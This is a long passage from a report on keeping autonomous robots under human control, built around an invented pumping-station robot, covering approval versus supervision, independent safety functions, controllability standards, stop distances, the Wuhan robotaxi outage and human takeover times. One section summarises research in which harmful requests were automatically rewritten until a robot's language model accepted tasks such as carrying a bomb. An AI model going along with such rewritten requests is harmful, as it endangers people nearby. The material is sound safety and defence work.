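| Absent | None in routine operation, though fixed safety constraints apply | Routine work, and physical stabilisation too fast for people |
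| Supervising | Can watch, interrupt, override or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Approving each action | Must agree before the system acts | Restoring or rearranging service, and other high-consequence decisions |
| Setting goals and limits | Decides the goals, safety limits and when to escalate | Crises and disaster recovery |

The choice of mode depends on the task's complexity, the risk, the consequences of an error, the time available, the mental load on the person, legal and ethical requirements, and what people and machines are each good at. A system can switch modes or use several at once. A pumping-station robot, for example, might walk under supervision and request approval at a valve.

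These criteria can conflict, and the paper does not rank them. A burst main requires action within minutes, which favours letting the robot act, but closing the wrong valve could cut off a hospital, which favours requiring human approval. The mode for crises is also odd if taken literally, because a system that works within limits set by people still acts alone inside them, and limits written in advance are least likely to fit a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen presumably expect people to revise the limits as the crisis develops, which requires someone with the time and authority to do it.

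Setting goals and limits is better understood as something people do for every robot, whatever other modes they use. Somebody chose what the pumping-station robot could do alone, even if only by accepting the factory settings.

### Supervising and approving

Sharma and Pursiainen consider the difference between supervising and approving crucial, because approval makes the person part of the decision. In practice, if the person does nothing, a robot that needs approval to turn a valve leaves it where it is, while a supervised robot turns it. Sheridan and Verplank drew the same boundary between levels 5 and 6 of their automation scale.

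Supervision offers little protection when an action is quick and hard to undo. If a robot's arm takes four seconds to close a valve, and the supervisor divides their attention equally among eight robots, they have a one-in-eight chance of looking at that robot when the arm starts to move. They would then have to recognise the mistake and send a command within the four seconds. When a robot is walking slowly down an empty corridor, the supervisor has much more time to intervene, and stopping it late does less damage.

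When a robot needs a supervisor's approval to turn valves, each approval should name one valve and one direction, and it should expire quickly. If the supervisor just approves "isolate line 3", the robot might treat this as permission to turn six valves. If the approval doesn't expire quickly, the robot might receive it while a pump is off and act four minutes later, after the pump has started.

A person who answers a machine's factual question has not necessarily approved what the machine does next. The remote agent in Austin, for example, answered a factual question about the bus. Before closing a valve, a robot should therefore ask "May I close valve 14?" and show the pump's status beside the question.

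### Actions too fast for a person

Sharma and Pursiainen exempt actions that are too fast for people, provided that the design ensures safety. They are right that people are too slow for some actions. Protective relays can detect a short circuit and trigger a breaker within a few cycles of alternating current, each lasting 20 milliseconds on a European grid, while a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to even the simplest signal. Protection against short circuits is a better example than their own, load balancing, because matching supply to demand mostly takes seconds or minutes.

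Grids have relied on automatic relays for about a century, and most of them follow simple rules that engineers set and test in advance. The need for speed justifies automating the decision, but not giving it to a learned model, whose behaviour is harder to test. Simple rules can also cause harm. During the 2003 blackout, a relay on a major Ohio line, operating as set, responded to heavy load and low voltage as if there were a short circuit and disconnected the line.

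For inspection robots, the exemption covers very little. A robot that takes three minutes to walk to a switch can wait a few more seconds for a person to answer. The exemption mainly applies to the robot's control of its own body. A four-legged robot on a wet floor adjusts its legs many times a second to stay upright, which is too fast for a person to approve each adjustment.

### A simple check on a complicated controller

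Written limits need enforcement, and a learned model is poorly suited to enforcing its own. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, addresses this problem. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when needed, such as a valve that releases steam before a boiler bursts. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the report's options include putting non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

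The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for Class III. A large model that chooses a robot's movements is hard to fit into Class I, which is a strong reason to keep the safety function separate from the model. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a successor, TS 22440, intended to contain requirements as well as guidance.

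Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, because the protection works while the machine is running. Lui Sha described an early version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does the normal work, and a much simpler, less capable one can keep the machine safe. A third component monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers must verify the simple controller and the switching component thoroughly, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

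The F-16 fighter jet has a system of this kind, which compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. It has saved several pilots who had passed out or become disoriented.

The pumping-station robot could use a similar check for walking. Suppose it starts to slow down 0.2 seconds after the safety function intervenes, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. From 1.2 metres per second, it covers 0.24 metres before it starts slowing and 0.36 metres while it slows, for a total of 0.6 metres. This takes 0.8 seconds, in which a person walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second covers another 0.96 metres. The safety function must therefore intervene when the person is about 1.6 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. This check requires only the distance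 and the two speeds, not an explanation of why the model chose that path.

A safety function between the model and the arm's motors could check each command to turn a valve. It would read the pump's status from the station's own control system and block the command if the pump were running or the reading were out of date. This would have prevented the technician's injury, even though the model would still have mistaken condensation for a leak. The check works because it doesn't use the robot's camera; a second program looking at the same image could easily have made the same mistake.

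A cautious safety function also stops the robot when nothing is wrong, and staff who lose patience may loosen it or switch it off. Uber loosened its safety function in this way when it added a one-second delay before braking.

### Permitted movements with a harmful purpose

A safety function can catch only what its designers expressed as a rule about something measurable, such as a limit on speed, force or position. It cannot detect the purpose of a movement. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used an automated method to rewrite harmful requests until a robot's language model accepted them. They got the Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, to accept tasks that included carrying a bomb to a target. A speed limiter would not have interfered, since the robot only had to walk.

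Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Closing either of two valves may be harmless when the other is open, but closing both cuts off a district. Engineers can prevent this with a rule that only one valve may be out of its normal position at a time, but they have to foresee the problem. A robot can also block an emergency exit by standing still, which breaks no limit on speed or force. A rule against blocking the exit works only if someone has marked the exit on the robot's map.

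One response is to check the robot's plans as well as its movements. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested such a system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). A separate language model, which an attacker's instructions do not reach, turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings. A second component uses formal logic to check the plan against these constraints. Under attack, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to less than 2.5%. The system still depends on a language model interpreting the rules correctly, and an attacker can keep trying, so it should supplement a simple safety function rather than replace it.

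### Instructions in ordinary language

Fixed limits are easiest to write for a robot with a fixed list of tasks. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements, have no such list. Li and colleagues recommend these models for translating general requests into robot joint positions, but caution that models that go straight from sensing to action are harder to interpret and need more testing after development.

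A robot told to "make sure line 3 is safe" could take a photograph, call the supervisor or close a valve. The company cannot approve every possible instruction, so it has to attach permissions to physical actions. The robot's arm should not turn a restricted valve without approval, whatever the instruction and whoever gave it.

Putting the limits into the instructions is a much weaker safeguard. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) altered simulated tasks on which vision-language-action models had performed well. Modest changes to the camera angle and the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect, and further tests suggested that the models largely ignored the instructions. Newer models may follow them more closely, but a company that types "never touch the red valves" into a prompt still needs a separate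 mechanism to prevent the robot from doing so.

A software update can also make an existing limit unsuitable. A robot that cannot open an electrical cabinet needs no rule against doing so until an update improves its grip. The imagined solar-farm robot in Porter and colleagues can update its models after every inspection, so it may soon differ slightly from the version that passed its tests. The water company can approve a specific version, repeat the tests before accepting another, and store the permissions where a model update cannot change them.

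### Permissions for the pumping-station robot

The following table is a cautious starting point for the invented robot. It applies only within the operating limits, and the robot may not take any action the table does not list.

| Action | Robot may decide alone | Needs approval each time | Forbidden | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Mapped routes, up to 1.2 m/s | Leaving a mapped route to get around an obstacle | Marked work areas; stopping in front of exits | Speed and distance check; door beacons |
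| Photographing | Gauges, pipes and floors on the inspection list | Any other equipment | Control-room screens; sending images outside the company | Camera lock by location; network firewall |
| Opening a panel | None | Listed instrument panels with no exposed live parts | Electrical cabinets | Arm lock; padlocks on cabinets |
| Turning a valve | Sampling taps | Listed valves, one at a time, with the pump confirmed off | Every other valve | Arm lock that reads pump status; mechanical locks |

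No single firm could complete the table, because the maker knows how fast the robot can stop, the integrator knows what the arm lock can read, and only the water company knows which valves keep a hospital supplied. The water company should make the final decision on valves, since it can judge how a closure would affect its customers.

Under the last row, if a pipe bursts while the radio link is down, the pump hall will flood while the robot waits for approval to close the valve. The company can accept that risk or write an exception in advance that lets the robot close valve 14 without asking when the link is down, the pump is off and the water is above a marked height. Somebody at the company would then have approved that closure before the emergency, and the company can record their name next to the rule.

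## Observing, commanding and stopping a robot

The permissions for the pumping-station robot assume that the supervisor can see what the robot is doing, that commands can reach it and that it will carry them out. Any of these can fail while the others still work. For example, a video feed may freeze while the robot keeps walking, or a stop command may arrive when the robot's arm is jammed on a valve.

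The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a voluntary technical specification that engineers call TS 8200. ISO and IEC publish most international technical standards.

### Two conditions

Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller well enough to be controlled, and can accept and carry out instructions that change its state. A state is a stage of operation, such as walking, waiting for approval or turning a valve. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent.

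A controller can observe a system by requesting readings, by receiving signals the system sends unprompted, or by watching what it physically does. The pumping-station supervisor watches mostly through the robot's own cameras. If the robot's computer freezes, the supervisor may keep looking at the last image it sent. A running clock on the video or a fixed camera in the pump hall would show the freeze.

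ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough for engineers to test it and that qualified people be able to observe it. This is easy for "turning a valve", because a sensor in the arm can measure the force. It is much harder for "mistaking condensation for a leak", because the robot's software cannot distinguish a false detection from a true one. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that engineers cannot determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so it may always have states that nobody has identified.

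Instructions reach a system through control points, the parts of its interface where a control can be applied. These may be software functions, physical switches or subsystems that receive signals. The pumping-station robot has a stop button on its back, a radio channel for commands and a software setting that lists the valves it may turn. A technician beside the robot can press the button, but the supervisor has to use the radio channel, which is available only while the link works. The integrator can change the list of valves, but not in the few seconds the arm needs to close one. An inspector should therefore ask who can use each control point, from where and how quickly.

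TS 8200 does not specify who that person should be. It describes the features of a controllable system but "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling", so the controller may even be software. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the controllability, and they count the second as the external agent. A robot whose only controller is an automatic speed limiter could arguably meet both conditions even if no person could stop it.

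This choice is reasonable for a document that covers every kind of AI system, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A water company that buys a robot built to TS 8200 gets a working stop channel, but whether anyone must be on duty to use it depends on a contract, a licence or a law.

### Safe, unsafe and out of control

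TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state. A robot therefore counts as unsafe if it cannot determine which of two identical corridors it is in, even when it is standing still with nobody nearby. The rule is strict but sensible for a supervisor who has to decide whether to intervene when a robot is not communicating.

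A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out instructions that would otherwise be feasible. ISO/IEC gives examples of causes, including a break in communication, a defect, a shortage of resources such as computing power, and a security problem.

A system can fail without being in an unsafe state. ISO/IEC give the example of an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan because it has misjudged the applicant's ability to repay. In the pumping station accident, by contrast, the robot unsafely closed a valve against a running pump while its arm, motors and radio all worked properly. A screen that reported only equipment faults would have shown none.

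The definition of a safe state is weak because almost any state can eventually lead to something unwanted. For example, a robot resting in a doorway is harmless until there is a fire and people need to get out. To make the definition testable, the water company would have to add a place and a length of time. It could define the robot as safe when it is sitting in a marked bay with its arm folded and its motors off, and can stay there for 24 hours without anyone's help.

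Intervening also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources spent on a control plus its effects on the surroundings, some of which they warn are irreversible. Reopening the valve after the accident would not have mended the burst joint. The cost also affects whether people use a control. If a technician has to drive forty minutes to restart the robot after every remote stop, a supervisor who is only slightly worried will probably let it carry on. A company that wants its supervisors to stop robots readily should make restarting them easy.

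### Controllability in control theory and car safety

Engineers in two older fields use "controllability" to mean other things, so a supplier could truthfully call a robot controllable in a sense that is of little use to its supervisor.

In control theory, the word goes back to the engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman, who defined it around 1960 for systems described by equations. The simplest kind has the form

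dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is a list of n quantities that describe the system's state, u is the input, A describes how the state changes by itself and B describes how the input changes it. The system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman showed that this is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that the input can push the state in n independent directions, either directly or through the system's own motion.

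The state of the robot walking along a straight corridor consists of its position and speed, and the input is its acceleration. The input directly changes only the speed, so B is (0, 1). Speed changes position, so AB is (1, 0). These two vectors are independent, so the rank is 2 and the robot is controllable. If the engineer adds the water level in the pump hall to the state, controllability requires a rank of 3, but the rank remains 2 because the robot's movement doesn't affect the water level.

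Kalman paired controllability with observability, which is whether someone can work out a system's state from its measurements. If the corridor robot reports its position over time, the supervisor can calculate its speed, but the supervisor can't work out its position from its speed alone without knowing where it started.

The pair resembles the two conditions in TS 8200, but Kalman's test concerns only whether a state can be reached. It puts no limit on the strength of the input, so in theory the corridor robot can stop in any distance, however short. If the real robot can slow by at most 3 metres per second every second, it needs at least 0.24 metres to stop from its normal walking speed of 1.2 metres per second. The equations also leave out the supervisor, who may be looking at another screen. Designers can use the rank condition to detect that a machine lacks a motor or a sensor, but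 not to establish that a person will be able to stop the machine in time.

In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. It is assessed for a particular hazard in a particular situation, such as sudden unwanted braking on a motorway. Class C0 covers hazards that are controllable in general. A hazard is in class C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

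Engineers combine this class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to determine how rigorously they must develop the equipment. There are four levels of rigor, from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a hazard that causes the worst injuries in the most common situations, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B.

High controllability is therefore a reason to set lower safety requirements for the machine. This makes sense when drivers can avoid the harm, but it also gives a manufacturer an incentive to overestimate their ability to do so. If it does, the driver gets a less reliable machine and is blamed for failing to correct it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

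The water company could borrow the approach of ISO 26262, although the standard does not apply to a robot in a pumping station. For each hazard, the company could estimate the share of people who would avoid the harm. The technician beside the burst joint had practically no chance of avoiding it, so the company would have to rely on the equipment to prevent that accident.

### How many trials are enough

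A claim that something works 99% of the time needs to be tested, but small tests prove less than people tend to expect. The test proposed earlier for the pumping station sends a robot to a restricted valve twenty times and requires it to stop every time. Even if the robot passes, twenty trials are too few to show that it would stop at least 99% of the time.

If the robot obeys with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Solving p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.861, the lowest success rate consistent with twenty straight successes at 95% confidence. A robot with a true success rate below about 86% would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so passing makes such a low rate implausible. The test does not rule out a rate of 90%, because a robot that ignores one command in ten would still pass all twenty trials about 12% of the time.

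Showing a success rate of 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a failure. A rate of 95% takes 59 trials, 99% takes 299 (because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), and 99.9% takes 2,995. If the robot fails once during the test for 99%, the engineer needs 473 trials in total, with no further failures. If the engineer instead restarts the count after each failure until one series succeeds, the test does not show a 99% success rate with that confidence.

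Testing a robot this many times is manageable. At one trial a minute, 299 trials take about five hours, and an automatic rig could run 2,995 in just over two days. Testing people is much harder, because few water companies employ 299 supervisors, and testing one supervisor 299 times shows only how that supervisor performs. The company can test the robot and the supervisors separately, but a reliable robot does not make up for a missed warning. If supervisors notice 90% of dangerous situations and the robot obeys 99.9% of commands, the two together work in slightly less than 90% of those situations.

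The trials must also resemble real use. Three hundred stops on a dry floor with a fresh battery provide little evidence of how well the robot will stop on a wet floor with a weak battery.

The assumption of independence is the easiest to overlook. If eight robots receive their commands through one server, a fault in the server affects all eight. Thousands of successful stops made while the server was working would not show what happens when it fails.

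### How much room a stop needs

Even a robot that obeys every command needs room to stop. Standards for industrial robots define the protective separation distance as the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it touches an approaching person. The person is usually assumed to walk at 1.6 metres per second.

Suppose the pumping-station robot is walking at 1.2 metres per second on a dry floor. It needs 0.1 seconds to react after its sensors detect a person, and 0.4 seconds to brake. The gap has three parts:

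- The person walks for the full 0.5 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 metres.
- The robot continues at full speed while it reacts and covers 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 metres.
- The robot then brakes at a steady rate, so its average speed is 0.6 metres per second and it covers 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 metres.

The total is 1.16 metres. The engineer must add a margin for the sensors' measurement errors and for how far a person's arm can reach before the sensors detect it.

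More than two-thirds of the gap comes from the person's movement, so shortening the robot's response matters more than it might seem. With the slower response assumed in the earlier example of a safety function, 0.2 seconds to react and 0.6 to brake, the gap grows to 1.88 metres. Such a response might be realistic on a wet floor. If the robot walks at half its normal speed on the dry floor and brakes equally hard, it stops in half the time and needs 0.60 metres. A robot that meets people in narrow corridors should therefore slow down well before they are close and stand still while they pass.

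This calculation applies to a stop that the robot's own sensors trigger. A stop command from the control room takes longer.

The link may also fail, so that no command arrives. Engineers usually guard against this with a regular signal from the control room, called a heartbeat. Suppose the signal arrives five times a second and the robot begins to stop after 0.6 seconds without one. It walks 0.72 metres in that time and another 0.36 metres while it reacts and brakes, a total of 1.08 metres. A shorter waiting time would reduce this distance but cause more needless stops when the radio signal briefly drops out.

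### When a stop is dangerous

Machine builders use three categories of stop, defined in the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1. The categories differ in what happens to the machine's power, which matters far more for a machine that needs power to stay upright than for a conveyor belt.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Four-legged robot on a level floor | The same robot on a staircase |
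|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Its legs fold and its body drops | It may tumble down the stairs |
| 1 | Cut once the machine has halted | It halts, sits down and switches off | It needs a stable posture before the power goes |
| 2 | Left on after the machine has halted | It stands still and keeps its balance | It stands still for as long as its battery and balance software work |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which cut power to the motors, because the motors themselves may be the danger. For a legged robot, category 1 is usually better, provided that someone has checked that the robot sits down before the power is cut. If the robot has lost control of its legs, it can't sit down in an orderly way, and cutting the power immediately may be the only option.

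Humanoids are harder to stop safely because they balance on two small feet. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Zhu Haifeng, a manager at the testing company TÜV SÜD, said that a humanoid may fall over when someone triggers its emergency stop. Zhu added that running up to the robot to press a button therefore increases the danger, and that many humanoids have no such button (胡, 2026). A wireless stop button would let people keep their distance, but it would bring back the problem of the radio link.

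The 1.16-metre gap calculated above is also too short if the robot falls, because a humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone about 1.7 metres away. In 2025, ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance. Meanwhile, a buyer can ask the maker how long the robot takes to reach a posture it can hold without power, and how far from its feet it can land if it falls first.

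Stopping the arm can cause as much trouble as stopping the legs. If the arm's brakes lock while its gripper is holding the wheel of a half-closed valve, a technician cannot turn the wheel to finish the job. The robot needs a manual release, and station staff need to know where it is.

A robot can stop neatly in the wrong place, as about a hundred cars did at once on 31 March 2026.

### The Wuhan outage

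Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi service, and Wuhan was one of its main cities. That evening, its driverless cars began stopping in the middle of the road. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped. Some were on elevated expressways, and other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries.

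*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service repeatedly and got no answer, while the app showed the trip as still in progress. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because of the fast traffic around him. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took almost two hours. Apollo Go offered him a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers.

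FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes another passenger who pressed the SOS button after a ten-minute wait and reached an agent within seconds. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes one who pressed it several times, was cut off each time and called customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered. The SOS button was the main control available to passengers, and it seems to have worked only for some. Too many simultaneous calls could explain the difference, but Baidu has not confirmed this.

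Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Three national agencies, including the industry ministry, then called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety. China also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies, including competitors whose cars had kept running, could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities.

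The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that the national review ended in late June and that some cities had gradually begun to issue permits again by July. In early August, passengers could again hail an Apollo Go car in three outlying districts of Wuhan. The return was evidently partial, and in November local officials were still describing road tests in one development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

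The investigation has produced very little usable public information. On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details of the cause, and in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or what it had done to fix it. Huxiu's 27 November account gives no official finding either.

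The police's early description, a suspected "system failure", could fit almost any cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together pointed to a breakdown in communication with the company's central system rather than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the outage, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the cloud, which it says triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that stopped the cars where they were. The commentary cites no official source for this, but its explanation fits the recorded message about the network and the number of cars involved.

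Lu's car eventually drove off the main carriageway, so its motor, steering and at least some of its sensors must have been working by then. If they had been working all along, the car could have left the traffic lane much sooner, and it stayed there because of how its designers had programmed it to respond to the fault.

In TS 8200's terms, a car stopped in a fast lane is in an unsafe state, and it is also out of control if it cannot receive instructions. Tests of individual cars would probably not have predicted this incident, because the cars appear to have failed together through a shared dependency. In a similar incident earlier, in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco after a power cut disabled the traffic lights. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) concluded that robotaxis that rely on central cloud systems are especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns.

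### Choosing a fallback

A machine's fallback is what it does when it can no longer operate normally. Stopping on the spot is simple enough to test thoroughly, and it doesn't rely on sensors or maps that may be faulty. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stoppage as a protective response to something unexpected. Stopping at once may well be the least bad choice for a car that has lost its cameras.

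But a car that has lost only its connection can still sense the road. Zhu Xichan told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over. The right fallback depends on what has failed, so the machine must be able to tell a lost connection from a broken sensor.

According to the hundred-day commentary, a draft of China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, completed in June 2026, required a car to find a reasonable response using its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The government published the final standard on 30 July, and it takes effect in July 2027. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the final standard specifies when a vehicle must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre and how the vehicle must carry it out.

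Under Shanghai measures in force since 30 October, summarised in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a company must send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. This limit is easy to check and suits a single breakdown. If a hundred cars stopped at once, however, the company would need nearly as many crews as cars, because a crew could seldom deal with one car and reach the next within 15 minutes.

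The pumping-station robot needs several fallbacks too. The following ones would be a reasonable start.

| What has failed | What the robot can still do | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | See, walk and locate itself | Release any valve, walk to the nearest marked bay and sit down |
| Estimate of its location | See and balance | Sit down on the spot, sound a buzzer and report the last known position |
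| Cameras | Balance and use the radio | Sit down on the spot and call the supervisor |
| One leg motor | See, use the radio and perhaps stand | Lower its body slowly, then cut the power |
| The server for all eight robots | See, walk and locate itself | Go to a separate bay for each robot |

Each row has exceptions. A robot that has lost its link should not release valve 14 while closing it under the company's flood rule. A robot that cannot determine its location may sit down in front of an emergency exit, so staff need a way to drag it clear without power. A robot on a staircase should reach the landing before sitting down, if it still can. The last row calls for separate bays because eight robots walking to the same bay could block the corridor leading to it.

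The company can test the last row directly by switching off the server without warning in the middle of a shift and recording where each robot ends up and how long it takes to get there. The trial has to include all eight robots while they are moving, with some on stairs and one with its gripper on a sampling tap. A second person should stand by at the station with the means to stop the robots by hand, since the supervisor will be unable to reach them.

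## Handing control to a person in time, and at scale

A robot that has sat down in a marked bay still needs somebody to decide what it does next. The need is more urgent when a robot is already doing something harmful and its software has detected nothing wrong. In both cases, a person has to take over. This transfer of control, a change in who or what holds the control points, works only if the person can act in time and is free to act.

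### The time budget

A supervisor can prevent harm only if everything that has to happen first takes less time than the harm does:

detection + transmission + noticing and understanding + deciding + execution < time before harm

Suppose the pumping-station robot closes the wrong valve against a running pump, and an old joint bursts 20 seconds after the arm starts turning the valve. The following times are illustrative, and a real company would have to measure its own.

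| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor on the pipe registers an abnormal rise in pressure | 3 |
| Transmission | The alarm reaches the control room | 1 |
| Noticing and understanding | The supervisor turns away from another robot, finds the right screen and works out which valve is closing | 12 |
| Deciding | The supervisor chooses between reopening the valve and stopping the pump | 5 |
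| Execution | The command travels back and the arm reopens the valve | 4 |
| Total | | 25 |

The joint bursts five seconds before the valve is open again. The machines take 8 of the 20 seconds available, which leaves 12 for a supervisor who needs 17. Even with instant detection and transmission, the total would be 21 seconds, which is still too long. A supervisor whose typical time was exactly 12 seconds would be too late about half the time, so the company should plan for a slow response, such as the slowest in a hundred trials.

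The supervisor therefore cannot be the safeguard against this hazard, however conscientious they are. The company could require approval before the robot touches the valve, so that the supervisor's 17 seconds pass before the pressure starts to rise. It could also fit an interlock, a device that blocks an action while a condition holds, such as the arm lock that reads the pump's status. Or it could slow the arm so that closing the valve takes a minute, which might give the supervisor time to intervene. Water engineers already close large valves slowly to prevent pressure surges.

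The same 25 seconds are ample for some other hazards. A robot walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 50 seconds to reach a flooded corridor 60 metres away. The company needs to compare the time needed with the time available for each hazard separately, and having a supervisor monitor the robot is adequate protection only where there is enough time to intervene.

### How quickly people take over

Most of the evidence on human takeover comes from cars that drive themselves and then hand control back to the driver. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. On average, drivers took 2.7 seconds to brake, steer or otherwise respond. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover, and more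 slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. Response times also tended to vary more between drivers where the average was longer, so an average is least useful for the slowest kinds of takeover.

In a later meta-analysis of 48 articles, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) looked at how well people took over as well as how fast, and found that drivers did worse if they had been busy with another task.

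The average of 2.7 seconds is much shorter than the 17 seconds in the valve example, but it measures something narrower, because a driver who has started to brake may not yet understand what is happening. The driver is also already in the right vehicle and facing the road, while a supervisor first has to find the right robot.

People take longer to resume control when nothing seems urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had been free to watch the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

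The experiment in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) is closer to a supervisor's job because the 34 participants watched a screen. They saw animated clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, and after each clip they placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged each car's speed relative to their own. Their accuracy about positions stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Twelve seconds is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a supervisor needs to understand what one of eight robots is doing, though it may take longer.

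### Watching a machine that usually works

In most of these experiments the takeover came within minutes. On a night shift it may come after six quiet hours.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied long watches for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far. According to *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Mackworth's task was duller than most control-room work, and people generally do better when signals are frequent and easy to see. But a reliable robot gives its supervisor few signals, and a valve closing by mistake looks much like normal operation.

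An alarm relieves the supervisor of constant watching, but people come to depend on it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flying task. All the students had the same accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

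Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than a water company's staff. However, in a review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias among experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

In the valve example, requiring approval before each action gives the supervisor enough time, but a supervisor who has approved 400 sensible requests may approve the 401st without looking at the pump status beside it. The company can test for this by adding fake requests that should be rejected and cannot move a real valve, much as airports insert images of weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see. If a supervisor rejects 29 of these in a row, spread over several weeks, the company has reasonable evidence that this person catches at least 90% of wrong requests.

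Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but loses the skill to do so through lack of practice. The cases the operator has to handle are also likely to be the hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

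A supervisor at the pumping station who last steered a robot's arm by hand eight months ago may be slow and clumsy when an emergency requires it. The company could schedule an hour of manual operation each month, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat and would seem pointless until the first emergency.

### Advice and driving at a distance

Robotaxi companies have the most experience helping machines remotely, and they distinguish two kinds of help. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates through a video link. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software continues to drive.

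In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey began an investigation that covered both the timing and the scale of handing control to a person. His office asked seven US companies 14 questions, including how long signals take to travel between the vehicle and the person. There is no federal limit on this delay.

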